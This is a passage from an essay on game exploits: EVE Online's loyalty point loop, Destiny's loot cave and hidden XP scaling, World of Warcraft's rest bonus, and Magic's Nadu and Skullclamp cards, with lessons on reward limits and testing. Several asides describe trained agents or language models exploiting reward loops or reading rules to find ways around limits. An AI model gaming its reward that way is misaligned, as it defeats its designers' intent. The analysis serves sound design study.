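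On 21 June, the day Aryth's account appeared, CCP announced that it had adjusted some average prices by hand and opened an investigation (CCP Navigator, 2012, *Recent exploit discovered with Factional Warfare Loyalty Points*). The company then changed the system to keep average prices from drifting away from real costs, but did not explain how the change worked.

In an interview for Prima Games' *CCP: EVE Online Players Possibly the Craftiest in the World*, CCP's security specialist Sean Conover, known in the game as CCP Sreegs, said the players had made points "in the low single-digit billions". The article also reports a haul of 5 trillion ISK, which CCP had not verified. At 2,000 ISK each, 2.5 billion points would be worth that much. But the players could turn points into ISK only by selling items to others, and Aryth describes the price of implants falling steeply as they did so, so the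 last points would have brought in far less than the first.

### Warnings before the release

Players had publicly pointed out both holes before *Inferno* came out. In the forum thread *New dev blog: Factional Warfare overhaul* (2012), a player called Orisa Medeem asked CCP to award half as much for surviving items, or nothing, to prevent an exploit. Another, Kusum Fawn, described driving the market price of a module worth about 100,000 ISK up to 100 million, then fitting the module to a frigate. Under the published formula, the reward for destroying the frigate would rise from 24 points to about 10,000.

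A third player, Petrus Blackshell, checked whether the survival of some cargo was enough by itself to make the exploit profitable. Someone who destroys 100 million ISK of their own cargo gets 10,000 points and loses about 50 million ISK, so each point costs 5,000 ISK, well above what it would sell for. The calculation is right for goods whose official value matches their cost, but not for datacores, which the game valued at more than four times what the players paid.

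On 10 May a CCP designer answered fourteen other questions in the thread, such as those about the store's interface and the rewards for capturing territory, but not these two. CCP did not explain in its later accounts whether the designers had missed the warnings or thought the average price protected them.

### Prices that are harder to move

The exploit gives some evidence about the ways players suggested to protect the average price. Before the release, Blackshell had hoped that CCP would average prices across the whole game, delay the updates and smooth out sudden changes. The average did cover the whole game, which stopped players from simply inflating a price in one region, but this did not protect items that hardly anyone bought anywhere. Delay and smoothing made the players wait, which they were willing to do. Blackshell also wanted CCP to use sellers' asking prices, which would have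 made matters worse, because a seller can ask any price without finding a buyer.

After the ruling, Vincent Athena proposed in *New dev blog: The FW Exploit 2012* that the points for destroying an item should never exceed what the faction store charges for it. This would have closed the datacore loop, since a datacore costs 25 points plus ISK and destroying it could never earn more than 25 points. Athena pointed out that the rule would not cover rarely traded goods from outside the store, such as unpopular ships. It also would not deal with two secret partners, one of whom raises a price while the other claims to have found the bargain through research.

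Later in the same thread, Sephira Galamore suggested giving more weight to trades at stations where many different people had traded recently. Weighting by the amount of money would have favoured the rich. Under Galamore's scheme, a private deal at a deserted station would count for little, so manipulators would have to trade in busy places, where a stranger could sell them the item at their own inflated price. Galamore thought that even a large alliance could not outweigh everyone else without creating a genuine market. That is plausible for popular goods, but few other people trade an implant that sells five times in three months, so an alliance could outweigh them. A limit on what the game will pay for such items seems safer than any average of so few sales.

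### What counts as an exploit

CCP had always allowed players to manipulate the market, and Engadget's *CCP addresses EVE faction warfare exploit, players punished* (2012) noted that this blurred the line between exploit and ordinary play. The starbase case had been clearer, because the company's rules already prescribed permanent bans for using a bug to create goods from nothing. The 2012 exploit combined things that players could normally do, such as trading at strange prices, owning several characters and shooting at members of an enemy militia.

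CCP nevertheless ruled that the whole sequence was an exploit because it let players print points, even if they had to spend ISK to do so. It also cited the size of the gains and the harm to others, since five people had overwhelmed a feature meant for every customer. Sreegs explained on the forum that CCP objected to players buying an item and "purposely blowing it up" to get more value in another currency, not to the market manipulation. He compared it to repeatedly buying a lamp in a shop, smashing it and having the manufacturer send you more than you paid.

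The players' best argument was a comparison with insurance. *EVE* pays out when an insured ship explodes, and the payout depends on mineral prices from some months before. When minerals became cheaper, players could build ships for less than the insurance was worth and destroy them for the money. They had done this on a large scale, and one pointed out that it had been legal. Weaselior, another member of Goonswarm, conceded that manipulating a price and then using it was clearly an exploit, but asked whether players could use a gap they had not created. Sreegs declined to rule on hypothetical cases, but his description of the offence covered anyone who destroyed goods for a profit in points, whoever had moved the price.

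Querns and others argued that points were not money, since players had to sell the items they bought with points, and the store charged ISK for those items as well. The loop did therefore take ISK out of the economy, but it also harmed players who had earned their points through missions. Implants became cheaper for buyers, so those players received less for their points. Querns agreed that making such vast numbers of points was "probably not right".

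Another player wanted to restrict the word to errors in implementation, and argued that this was not one. By that definition, only the payment for surviving cargo might have qualified, and even that is doubtful, because the published formula included all cargo. In the terms used here, the inflated average was a rule exploit, because the code calculated the average as designed but nobody at CCP had intended the result. Haifisch Zahne objected that CCP was punishing the players for success, since CCP had cited the volume of their gains. The objection is partly right, because players cannot easily tell in advance how much profit is too much. Intent is a clearer guide, because CCP had created the reward to encourage fights between players, and destroying one's own cargo ship is clearly not a fight.

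The player Mme Pinkerton asked how CCP knew the "real value" of anything when players can manipulate any price. Sreegs replied that he compared an item's current cost with its rolling average and left the philosophical question to others. That comparison is enough to detect the loop, because the loop depends only on the gap between the current cost and the average.

### Rewards for reporting, and a report two weeks late

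CCP had been trying to get players to report such faults sooner. In September 2011, CCP Sreegs explained in *Responsible Disclosure* why the existing channels did not work for security problems. The staff who read petitions were not security experts and might not see how serious a problem was, and bug reports had a similar weakness. Forum posts were worse, because anyone who read them could exploit the fault until CCP fixed it. He asked players to email the security team with enough detail to reproduce the fault, and offered rewards under the working title "PLEX for Snitches". PLEX is an in-game item that players can exchange for subscription time.

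He also gave players a reason to report an exploit before experimenting further. CCP could tell from its logs that someone had used an exploit, but not why. Earlier that year, according to Engadget's *EVE security devblog explains recent forum exploit* (2011), CCP had banned at least one player who reported a hole in its new forum and then abused it to force the company to act.

The five players who used the points exploit reported it themselves after about two weeks. CCP took away the points and items they had gained, refunded the ISK they had invested and left their accounts in good standing. The person who made the report received the usual reward. Sreegs complained in the ruling that the players should have told CCP before using the system, and that two weeks of testing should not bring anyone a large benefit.

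The penalty did little to support his complaint. If a player would gain G from an exploit, gets caught with probability p, and loses only the gains when caught, the expected profit is (1 − p)G. This is never negative, so on average the player loses nothing by using the exploit. A further fine F makes the exploit unprofitable only if pF is greater than (1 − p)G. With an 80% chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed a quarter of the gain. The late report also earned the same kind of reward as a prompt one, so the only disadvantage of waiting was the risk that CCP would be less lenient. Several people on the forum thought the five had been punished too lightly, and one believed that CCP would have banned any other group.

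A harsher ruling would have discouraged players from reporting exploits they had used, since they would expect a ban even if they came forward. The starbase corporations kept quiet until someone else reported the bug. A company could encourage reports and still discourage the use of exploits by sparing players who report one but reducing their reward according to how long they used it. It also has to act on the reports. Athena rejected the idea that players may use an exploit to force CCP to act, but added that CCP had left the starbase bug in place for a very long time and had offered the players who reported it only a workaround.

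Prompt reporting did work in June 2013, when a player noticed that a new version of the game's online encyclopedia might be leaking information. CCP Stillman (2013) wrote in *EVElopedia downtime extended* that CCP had put the new version online only hours earlier. The company took the site down, began an investigation and rewarded the player.

### The exploit returns

The points exploit came back eleven years later. CCP Games' *Exploit Notification* (2023), published on 30 November, two weeks after the *Havoc* expansion, reported that some groups had manipulated the market and destroyed their own characters, in some cases hundreds of times, to collect a new faction's points. CCP warned the worst offenders and confiscated their points and the blueprints they had bought. It also put the exploit back on its public list of forbidden practices, so it was again relying on a rule as well as on the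 code to prevent the behaviour.

The 2012 remedy may have caused a problem elsewhere. In May 2025 a CCP developer told an interviewer that researching the blueprints of the largest ships had become so expensive because the cost now depended on the game's estimate of an item's value. He blamed errors in those estimates on the old faction warfare exploit. *High BPO Research Costs And An Old FW Loyalty Point Exploit* (2025), a post about the interview on the blog The Nosy Gamer, connects the errors to the code CCP added in 2012 to keep average prices in line. The blogger infers from the events of 2023 that someone at CCP had removed the protection for *Havoc*, and did not know whether the company had since restored it. CCP has not confirmed the removal, and the exploit could also have returned because the new faction's rewards bypassed the old code.

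## Destiny: the loot cave and limits on repeated reward

The exploits in *EVE Online* depended on a programming mistake or on careful preparation. In *Destiny*, an online shooter that Bungie released on 9 September 2014, players only had to stand on a hillside and shoot into a cave.

Enemies in *Destiny* sometimes leave an engram when they die, a coloured crystal that a character in the game's main town decodes into a weapon, armour or another item. Players reach level 20 by earning experience points, but after that they advance only by finding better equipment, so engrams become much more important.

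### How the cave worked

The loot cave was a rule exploit, which Matthew Gallant's *The Loot Cave* (gangles.ca, 2014) traces to a combination of a few rules. In Skywatch, the area around the cave, enemies reappeared six seconds after they died. The game stopped them from reappearing while a player was near, but it didn't check whether a player could see the spot, and the hills opposite gave a clear view into the cave from a safe distance. Any enemy, however weak, could drop the high-quality equipment that the game calls legendary.

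The enemies were easy targets because they ran straight for the mouth of the cave, heading for a hilltop where the designers wanted them to fight, and ignored gunfire on the way. Any that got out ran on out of sight, and the game did not replace them while they were alive, so each escape left fewer targets. Gallant thought the loop needed at least two strong players who kept firing, and he wasn't surprised that Bungie had failed to foresee such cooperation between strangers.

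On 25 September, about a week after the cave became widely known, Bungie raised the respawn delay in Skywatch to 40 seconds. *1.0.1.5 Patch Notes + Dev Notes (Destiny)* lists four other areas where the delay rose from 10 or 20 seconds to 40. If players kill an enemy the moment it appears, a six-second delay allows 600 kills an hour for each enemy in the cave, and a 40-second delay allows 90. The developers admired how quickly players had organised themselves, but wrote that "shooting at a black hole for hours on end" was not how they had dreamed people would play. They promised more engrams for completing activities.

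Those came on 1 October, when Bungie's *Update 1.0.2* (2014) added engrams to the possible rewards for special daily and weekly missions and for a set of strikes, which are team missions with a powerful boss at the end. The special missions gave engrams only the first time a player completed them each day or week, so players could not keep repeating them for more. The update notes listed no such limit for strikes.

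### The next caves

Within hours of the hotfix, a YouTube channel called PS4Trophies had shown a replacement. TechRaptor's *New Loot Cave Discovered in Destiny* (2014) repeated the channel's claim that enemies there also reappeared every six seconds. Futter (2014), in *Another Destiny Magic Treasure Cave Has Been Discovered*, pointed out that the spot was really a door. According to The Christian Post's *Bungie Closes Down Destiny Loot Cave and Inserts an Easter Egg*, a patch on 14 October apparently closed that spot too, and another one turned up. Bungie also put a heap of remains in the original cave, and players who disturbed it got the message "A million deaths are not enough for Master Rahool", a reference to the character who decodes engrams.

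The hotfix could not prevent any of this, because it changed only the delay in five named areas. Gallant considered broader remedies but saw drawbacks. Longer delays everywhere might empty the areas where beginners fight, and if weak enemies dropped no legendary equipment, much of the world would have nothing to offer players above level 20. He preferred to make the advanced missions more rewarding, as Bungie was planning to do. Digital Trends' *Destiny's loot cave is no more* similarly argued that players gathered at the cave because they felt something was lacking elsewhere. But better missions only compete with a loop, and players may abandon them whenever they find a faster loop.

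### What Bungie's data showed

John Hopson, a researcher at Bungie, gave a different account at the Game Developers Conference in 2015. According to Kotaku's *Bungie Explains Why They Really Killed Destiny's Loot Cave*, he said Bungie had known about the cave before release and hadn't cared, because it gave no more loot per minute than anything else. Players who shot into it earned less per hour than they would have by playing normally. Bungie closed it because players were reporting each other for cheating more than at any other time. Some reported the people who farmed the cave. Others walked into it to stop the enemies from reappearing, and the farmers reported them.

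GameSpot's *Destiny Reaches 17 Million Users, Dev Talks Loot Caves* reports that Hopson thought players cared about how much loot they got for their effort. Suppose a mission gives 10 engrams an hour and the cave gives 8, but the mission takes four times as much concentration. The cave then gives more than three times as much loot for the same effort. This resembles Koster's example of the button and the monster. But Hopson was guessing at the motive, since a record of loot per hour does not show why players chose the cave.

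Many readers of Kotaku Australia, which carried the same report, did not believe Hopson. One had received far more legendary engrams from a short time at the cave than from all their normal play. Several suspected that Bungie had compared loot per enemy and forgotten that players at the cave spent no time walking or waiting for the game to load, but Hopson spoke of loot per minute and per hour. Neither report of the talk gives his figures, and an average might include people who tried the cave alone or let the enemies escape. A well-organised group could have beaten ordinary play even if the average visitor did not. Bungie's notes from 2014 had promised to make cave farming less efficient, which suggests that Bungie thought it was efficient at the time.

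Players may also have overestimated the cave because they judged it by what they could see. Legendary engrams were purple, but at the time they often decoded into ordinary blue equipment. A group at the cave saw purple crystals pile up and learned only later, in town, what they contained. One of the Australian readers remembered getting plenty of them but ending up with only "blue trash". Some mission rewards were easy to miss. Bungie admitted that the Vault of Glass, which held some of the most coveted loot, gave it out without fanfare, and that the screen at the end of a daily mission left out some of what the player had earned. After the October update, purple engrams always yielded legendary items.

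Before release, Bungie decided to leave the cave in the game on the basis of loot figures alone. Nothing in those figures suggested that players would quarrel over it. But Bungie could not have learned from complaints how much loot the cave gave, or that players divided their time fairly evenly between the game's activities.

### Paying less for each repetition

A longer delay limits how fast players can earn reward from a loop, but not the total they can earn. Designers can also use diminishing returns, which make each repetition worth less than the one before, or a cap, after which repetitions are worth nothing. In the earlier example, where finishing the level is worth 100 points and each lap of the loop is worth 3, the number of laps needed to match the reward for finishing depends on the rule.

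| Reward for the loop | Most the loop can pay | Laps needed to match 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points every lap | unlimited | 34 |
| 3 points, first lap only | 3 | never |
| 3 points, then half as much each lap | just under 6 | never |
| The same, but never less than 4% of 3 points | unlimited | 790 |

If the first lap gives a reward of r and each later lap gives a fraction q of the one before, the total stays below r/(1 − q). Any minimum reward per lap, however small, removes that limit. Few people would run 790 laps for 100 points, but a trained agent might, so a minimum low enough to deter players may not deter an agent in a training environment with long attempts.

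### Destiny 2's hidden scaling

The 4% comes from the sequel, *Destiny 2*, in which Bungie reduced the reward for fast repetition without telling anyone. After level 20, players who filled their experience bar received a bright engram, a package of items such as ships and colours for their armour. Bungie also sold bright engrams for real money.

In November 2017, a player called EnergiserX checked whether the bar moved as fast as it should. PC Gamer's *Bungie admits hidden scaling system changes Destiny 2 XP gains* describes how EnergiserX recorded a week of play, entered every award shown on screen into a spreadsheet and measured how many pixels each one added to the bar. The bar was 360 pixels long and a level took 80,000 points, so each pixel represented about 222 points. A program that tracks players' statistics provided a second measurement.

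When EnergiserX killed one enemy at a time and waited for the points to arrive, the experience received matched the amount displayed. In ordinary play, EnergiserX received only about half of the displayed points. The loss was larger after two public events in a row, which give a lot of experience quickly. EnergiserX estimated that the game could cut awards to 4% of the displayed value, but allowed for a decent margin of error.

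Bungie confirmed the scaling and switched it off. The system had given more experience for long activities and less for those that players could repeat quickly. GameSpot's *Destiny 2 Dev Says It "Betrayed" Players By Failing To Disclose Details* quotes the company's reason, which was to keep slower activities as rewarding as intense grinding "without confusing variations in displayed XP values". Bungie conceded that its silence had betrayed players' expectations of transparency.

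Then players noticed that a level now took 160,000 points. Bungie confirmed the change only afterward, and PC Gamer's *Destiny 2 now requires twice as much XP to earn levels* (2017) put the overall gain from the two changes at about 6%. The article accepted that Bungie could set any rate it liked but objected to the secrecy.

The scaling also interfered with a promotion. Boxes of Pop-Tarts came with a booster that gave 25% more experience for four hours, which encouraged players to play as intensively as possible while it lasted. The booster would leave a player worse off if earning experience faster lowered the scaling factor by more than a fifth, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. Erik Osborne, Bungie's marketing director, said in a podcast reported by Twinfinite that players without information will assume the studio is greedy. Players had some grounds for assuming this because bright engrams were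 on sale.

### World of Warcraft's bonus for rest

Blizzard announced the limit in its game *World of Warcraft* from the start. In Engadget's *Rob Pardo speaks about Blizzard game design* (2010), Pardo, Blizzard's head of game design, recalls that players in the beta, the test before release, earned experience at a rate that began at 100% and gradually dropped to 50% if they played for a long time. They hated it, so Pardo doubled the experience needed to reach the maximum level and made the rate start at 200% and drop to 100%. Players applauded the change.

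Both versions require the same number of kills. If a level takes 1,000 points and a monster gives 10 to a fresh character and 5 to a tired one, the fresh character needs 100 kills and the tired one 200. If the level takes 2,000 points and the monster gives 20 and 10, they still need 100 and 200 kills. Psychology of Games' *Framing and World of Warcraft's Rest System* (2010) compares this to a conference that replaced its late registration fee with an early registration discount.

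The patch notes from the beta show that players had reasons besides the wording to prefer the new system. According to GameBanshee's *World of Warcraft Patch Notes* (2004), the first version already gave rested players a bonus, and exhausted players received a quarter of the normal experience. Engadget's *WoW Archivist* (2014) puts the top tier at 200%, so a character in that tier earned eight times as much per kill as an exhausted one. A later patch, reproduced in GameBanshee's *World of Warcraft PvP Patch Released*, left three tiers of 200%, 150% and 100%, which reduced the ratio to two. It also let characters rest anywhere, although they recovered four times faster at an inn.

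Some players also saw through the wording. Penny Arcade (2004) observed during the beta that if players start with a bonus, the normal amount feels like a penalty. A commenter on the Psychology of Games article remembered that outrage returned after the change and faded only when Blizzard cut the experience needed for each level shortly before release. The forum discussions from the time have disappeared, so this account rests on memory, as Pardo's does. The presentation probably helped, but the case is poor evidence of how much.

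Because players knew about the limit, they could also plan around it. Each character had its own rest state, so the writer at Penny Arcade intended to keep two and switch whenever one got tired.

### Whether an agent could tell the difference

An announced limit gives players a reason to change what they do, such as moving on after completing the daily mission once or logging off when the bonus runs out. A hidden limit reduces their reward without showing them what would raise it, which spoils the feedback they need to learn the game. Players can't optimise around a rule they don't know about, but in *Destiny 2* that advantage ended when someone found the limit by keeping a careful spreadsheet.

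An announcement does not affect an agent that learns only from reward. *Destiny 2*'s display would not mislead such an agent if its reward were the experience it actually received. Pardo's rewording would not matter either, because doubling every reward leaves the best strategy unchanged, though it can affect how smoothly training runs. Adding a fixed bonus to every step, however, makes longer attempts more attractive.

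A designer can hide from an agent how often it has already collected a reward. Suppose the agent makes ten choices in each attempt. One option always gives 4 points. The other gives 10 the first time and half as much each time after that. An agent that can track the count should take the second option twice, for 10 and 5 points, and then switch, for a total of 47. If it can neither observe nor remember anything that distinguishes one choice from the next, its best strategy is to pick the second option at random about one time in five, for an average of about 45. Always picking it would earn only about 20. Hiding the count slightly lowers this agent's reward and makes its behaviour less predictable, but it gives the agent no reason to suspect the designer of greed.

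A language model can read the rule in its instructions, so announcing the limit could help it switch after two turns on its first attempt. It could also use the rule to look for a way around the limit, as *World of Warcraft*'s players did with a second character.

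## Magic: The Gathering: a card changed after playtesting ended

Bungie could close its loot cave by changing a number in a program, but Wizards of the Coast, which publishes the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, cannot correct cards that players already own. Its designers have to find faults before the cards are printed, in playtests, where people play the unfinished game. In 2024 one card went to print with wording that nobody had playtested. Michael Majors, who led the design of the set, explained how this happened in an article for the company.

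### Two versions of Nadu

Each player brings a deck, usually of 60 cards. Some cards are lands, which produce mana, the resource that pays for most other cards. A player normally draws one card and plays one land each turn, so anything that provides extra cards or lands is valuable. Many effects target something, meaning that the player using the effect must choose a particular creature or other card for it to act on.

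Nadu, Winged Wisdom is a three-mana creature card. For almost all of its development, it rewarded its owner whenever an opponent targeted one of the owner's cards in play. The owner turned over the top card of their deck and put it into play if it was a land, or into their hand otherwise. The reward made up for a threatened loss, since opponents usually target a card to get rid of it. The printed version gives the same reward under different conditions.

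| | Tested version | Printed version |
|---|---|---|
| What someone has to target | any of the owner's cards in play | one of the owner's creatures |
| Who has to target it | an opponent | anyone, including the owner |
| Limit on the reward | none | twice per turn for each creature |
| Other ability | owner can play most cards at any time | none |

The change in the second row made the loop possible. The tested version needed no limit because opponents decided how often to trigger the reward. Under the printed version, owners could trigger it themselves if they could target their own creatures for little mana. An old card called Shuko let them do this for no mana at all. Shuko is a piece of equipment that a player can attach to a creature as often as they like during their own turn. Each attachment targets the creature and so earns a card, which it would not have done under the tested version.

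The new limit did not stop the loop, because it applied to each creature separately. Five creatures could earn ten cards a turn, and players could make more creatures. Springheart Nantuko, from the same set, can create a small Insect whenever a land comes into play, so a land from the top of the deck brought a new creature that could earn two more cards. *World of Warcraft*'s limit on experience had the same weakness because it applied to each character separately.

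Karsten (2024), in *Metagame Mentor*, lists the 60-card deck with which Simon Nielsen won the biggest tournament of that summer. Eight of its 26 lands can fetch another land directly from the deck, so a player has to turn over only 52 cards to get through all 60. If every land brings an Insect and every Insect yields two cards, 26 lands yield exactly 52 cards. This rough calculation ignores the cards drawn before the loop begins, and a run of cards without a land can still end the loop early. Still, it shows how close the limit was to working, since one reward per creature would have yielded only 26 cards from the same lands.

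Some players said at the time that a limit of one would have been enough. Majors wrote that if he had understood the risk, he would have replaced the whole text rather than adjust a number.

### A sprint, then a round of checks

Nadu belonged to *Modern Horizons 3*, a set made for the tournament format Modern, which allows cards from more than twenty years of the game's history. A new card can therefore combine with thousands of old ones. A small group of contractors and a few of Wizards' own play designers tested the set. They worked for fewer weeks than the company's usual testing takes, but more intensely, because they had no other duties. They played the original Nadu in several decks and considered it a useful supporting card.

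After the sprint, people from various departments reviewed the whole set, as they do for every release. In one meeting, participants worried that Nadu's other ability would cause trouble in Commander, a popular casual format. The ability let Nadu's owner play most cards at any time, including on an opponent's turn. Majors removed it, but then couldn't see who would want the card, so he rewrote the rest to give Commander players something to build a deck around. He overlooked the abilities that cost no mana, and so did the last group to review the card. By then it was too late to playtest the new version.

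The reviewers could prompt a change but had no time to test it, and the contractors who could have tested it had finished their work. The contractors might have caught the problem, judging by what happened with Amped Raptor, another card in the set. An early version of it led to a deck that wasn't too strong, but the deck's decisive turns took very long and the testers didn't enjoy it. They tried several smaller changes, which failed, and the designers then redesigned the card. Nadu also led to very long turns, and it was too strong as well.

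### What tournament players did with the card

Players found the combination of Nadu and Shuko during the preview season, when Wizards shows new cards before they go on sale. Their early decks were fragile or used Nadu as an afterthought, and Majors considered the card strong at that point but not strong enough to ban. At the Pro Tour in Amsterdam on 28–30 June, 243 players competed for $500,000 in prizes (Karsten, 2024, *Pro Tour Modern Horizons 3 Metagame Breakdown*), so they had good reason to look for the best version of the deck.

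Earlier decks had relied on Thassa's Oracle, a card that wins the game once its owner has drawn the whole deck but is weak before that. The best teams removed it and won with a reward loop built from cards that were also useful outside the loop. Once the deck had shrunk to three lands, the player used Shuko to put them into play, tapped them for mana and used that mana to copy a creature called Endurance. The player then sacrificed the lands, and the new Endurance put them back into the deck. Each repetition restored the starting position and left some mana over. The winning turn could take ten minutes or more, according to Cards Realm's *Mark Rosewater shares his thoughts on the Nadu controversy*.

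Of the 243 players, 49 brought the main type of Nadu deck. They won 178 matches and lost 122, a win rate of 59.3%, excluding draws and matches between two such decks. Karsten gives a 95% confidence interval of 53.5% to 64.9%, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. Two notorious Modern decks of earlier years had won 54% and 56% at comparable events. The Nadu decks without Thassa's Oracle won more, at 64.6%, though part of that must be due to their players, who were mostly Pro Tour veterans. Skill explains less of the Nadu deck's overall win rate, because it also won 59.1% of its matches in the side tournaments at the same convention.

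Davis (2024) recalls in *I'm Going Back to the World Championship* that everyone expected Nadu, yet it still filled almost half of the top 32 places. Magic.gg's *Pro Tour Modern Horizons 3 Top 8 Highlights* lists Nadu decks for five of the last eight players, including all four semifinalists.

### Skullclamp and the drawback that helped

Wizards had let an untested late change through twenty years earlier. Skullclamp, from the 2004 set *Darksteel*, is a piece of equipment that gives its owner two cards when the creature wearing it dies. According to Card Kingdom's *On This Date in Magic History*, which follows an account by Aaron Forsythe, who worked in Wizards' research and development department, the card originally cost three mana to play and two to attach, had no other effect and was harmless. Late in development, the designers decided to strengthen the set's equipment and lowered both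 costs to one. A month of testing remained, but nobody tried the new version.

One of the late changes to Skullclamp looked like a drawback. According to a 2004 Star City Games article, the card had at one stage raised a creature's toughness by 2, whereas the printed version lowers it by 1. A creature dies when its toughness reaches zero, so attaching Skullclamp kills any creature with a toughness of 1. The two cards a player draws when the creature dies were supposed to be compensation for losing it, but now a player could pay one mana to kill a weak creature of their own and draw two cards. Wizards often sent its testers a memo about changes that could affect tournament play, but nobody sent one about Skullclamp.

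A reward for a loss, such as CCP's points for destroyed ships, is safe only if the loss outweighs the reward or players can't cause the loss themselves. Nadu's tested version met the second condition because only an opponent could trigger the reward.

According to Star City Games' *Mixed kNuts*, 72% of the top-eight decks at that year's Regionals, a set of qualifying tournaments, contained four Skullclamps, the maximum allowed. Wizards banned the card in June, about four months after its release. It was the first ban in five years in Standard, the format for recent sets.

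The 2004 article in Star City Games replied to another writer, Jon Kaus, who had demanded that Wizards test every card in its final form. The article pointed out that most small changes, such as whether a five-mana beast has a toughness of 3 or 4, make no difference to tournaments. Kaus also wanted a list of effects that would always get extra scrutiny, such as card drawing, mana production and spells that cost nothing. The article said that Wizards already had such a list.

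A list of this kind would have flagged Nadu for drawing cards, but not for the free ability, because that was on Shuko. To find the loop, someone had to ask which existing cards could target a creature for free. A designer can answer that by searching a card database, without playing a game. Choosing the right question is harder, but here the new text made it almost obvious, because Nadu's owner got a card every time a creature became a target.

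### Tester-hours and player-hours

Forsythe told players in 2004 that they outnumbered the testers by "several million to under 20". Mark Rosewater, the game's head designer, made the same point after the Nadu ban, in a post that Cards Realm reproduces. He says that the game has tens of millions of players, and that they play with a new set as much in one minute as his staff can in all their testing.

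Wizards has not published its testing hours, but an illustration shows this is about right. Twenty testers playing 40 hours a week for ten weeks would play for 8,000 hours, or 480,000 minutes. If the game has 20 million players and 1% of them are playing at any moment, the players match that total in 2.4 minutes.

Suppose also that a group needs 20,000 hours of play, on average, to find a particular exploit. The chance of finding it in H hours is then 1 − e^(−H/20,000). All the figures in this table are invented except the number of players at the Pro Tour.

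| Group | People | Hours each | Total hours | Chance of finding the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal testers | 20 | 400 | 8,000 | 33% |
| Pro Tour players, practising | 243 | 60 | 14,580 | 52% |
| Players in the first week | 200,000 | 5 | 1,000,000 | nearly 100% |

Doubling the testers' hours would raise their chance to 55%, a large improvement, but programs that play the game could add many more hours.

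The difference in hours explains why some exploits will always get through, but it does little to excuse missing Nadu's. The testers never played with the final text, and the public found the combination during previews, mostly by reading the card and remembering others. The number of readers explains the miss better. If each experienced reader has a 1% chance of thinking of Shuko, there is an 18% chance that at least one of 20 reviewers will think of it, and at least one of 1,000 such readers almost certainly will. Wizards gets this larger review for free, but only after the cards have gone to print.

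### Majors's lessons and Rosewater's reply

Majors drew two lessons. The first was that every group that reviews a set should give its feedback while there is still time to act on it. He believed the final Nadu would have been better if the contractors had examined it during their sprint. The second was that designers should be more cautious when they can't reach a clear conclusion about a card. He hadn't known that Shuko was powerful with Nadu, but he had known that he didn't fully understand what the new text could do. That should have led him to seek more opinions and, if those didn't settle the matter, to fall back on something he understood better.

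The second lesson is useful because designers can often tell that they haven't thought a rule through, even when they can't spot the exploit. Majors still wanted to take risks. Wizards knew that two other powerful cards in the set, Ugin's Labyrinth and Chthonian Nightmare, might go wrong, but released them because it thought the excitement was worth the risk, a judgement nobody had made about Nadu.

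Many players demanded an end to late changes. Rosewater replied that there is always a last day for changes, wherever Wizards puts it, and that an earlier deadline would leave designers fewer rounds of playing, collecting feedback and revising. He said the vast majority of late changes improve the game, and that without them many more broken cards would get through. He thought the team's mistake was overlooking abilities that can be activated for no mana, which Wizards had stopped making but which survive in older formats, rather than designing for Commander.

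Rosewater is right that no schedule can remove the last day. In response to a copy of his post titled *The Nadu Situation*, a reader called Spzi said that the length of testing is still a business decision. As an extreme example, Spzi suggested that a company could release a set only after three months of testing in which nobody found anything worth changing, but did not expect Wizards to adopt this policy.

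Wizards could also keep its deadline but restrict late changes. In the final weeks, designers could go back to a version they had tested or cut an ability, but not write a new ability. Majors could then have removed the ability that worried his colleagues and left the rest of Nadu alone. Perhaps few people would have played the card, but it would not have ruined tournaments. A rule that only allowed designers to weaken cards would be less safe, because a change can look like a weakening when it isn't, as Skullclamp's drop in toughness did. People who edit a training environment after testing it face the same choice between a new fix and a version whose behaviour they know.

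The high success rate of late changes doesn't show that they are worth making either, because a failure can do far more harm than a success does good. If a good late change has benefit b, a bad one does harm L, and a fraction q of them are bad, late changes do more good than harm on average only when (1 − q)b is greater than qL. If L is 500 times b, no more than about one change in 500 can be bad. Rosewater called mistakes "a truly small percentage" but gave no figure.

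### Banning a card that cannot be patched

Wizards banned Nadu in Modern on 26 August 2024, eight weeks after the Pro Tour. It scheduled ban announcements to follow the release of new sets, and the previous one had fallen in the week of the tournament. Wizards had told players in advance that it would make no changes to Modern on that date, so that they could prepare. In its August announcement, Wizards of the Coast (2024) admitted that the timing had made the last month and a half of Modern fairly stagnant. Players expected the ban but knew that Nadu still gave them the best chance of winning. Wargamer's *Format-warping MTG card Nadu escapes emergency ban* had warned that players would feel pressure to buy expensive cards, including Shuko, that were sure to lose value.

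The deck had done worse since the Pro Tour, partly because the long Endurance loop was impractical under the time limits of online play. Majors still wanted a ban because the deck took up other people's time and was no fun to face. Banning Shuko would not have been enough, because players could have switched to similar equipment such as Lightning Greaves. Wizards often follows this reasoning when two cards are too strong only in combination, and bans the one more likely to cause trouble with other cards, including cards it has yet to make.

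A ban is a crude remedy because it also removes every harmless use of the card. Wizards has occasionally changed how printed cards work, such as the group called companions, but then the words on the card no longer match the rules. It has more freedom in its online game, *MTG Arena*. In one Arena format, it weakened three cards from a dominant deck, and the deck remained popular but no longer stood out. In another, it kept Nadu legal and matched players who used the card with stronger opponents.

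Bans do have the advantage of being reversible. In May 2026 Wizards allowed Umezawa's Jitte in Modern for the first time since creating the format in 2011. It also unbanned Violent Outburst after only about two years, because players now had better answers to the card.

### The bans of 2025 and 2026

Wizards has improved its response to mistakes. After the Nadu ban, it moved its ban announcements to fit the tournament seasons, but this made them less frequent, with the next one almost four months away. *Banned and Restricted November 10 2025* (Klomparens, Klomparens and colleagues, 2025) conceded that the schedule had hurt competitive Standard, especially in the previous three months, and promised more dates for 2026. By May 2026, the next announcement was only six weeks away.

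There is less sign of progress in finding exploits before release. The main card banned from Standard in November 2025 was Vivi Ornitier. The designers had missed its combination with Agatha's Soul Cauldron, and the resulting deck had taken at least five of the top eight places at each of three large tournaments. The combination again paired a new card with an older one, although the ban announcement doesn't mention a late change. More time for testing can't guarantee that designers will find an exploit. They also missed a loop with Amalia Benavides Aguirre while playtesting the set that introduced the card. The loop could run forever and force a draw.

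Proft's Eidetic Memory was banned on the same day as Vivi, but the designers had tested it and correctly judged it to be of medium strength among the cards of the time. Seven months later, a new set provided better partners for it, and others followed. Klomparens and colleagues concluded that they should have considered how likely they were to make more such partners, which was "extremely" likely. Even a sound test of a card's final text can therefore go out of date when the cards around it change.

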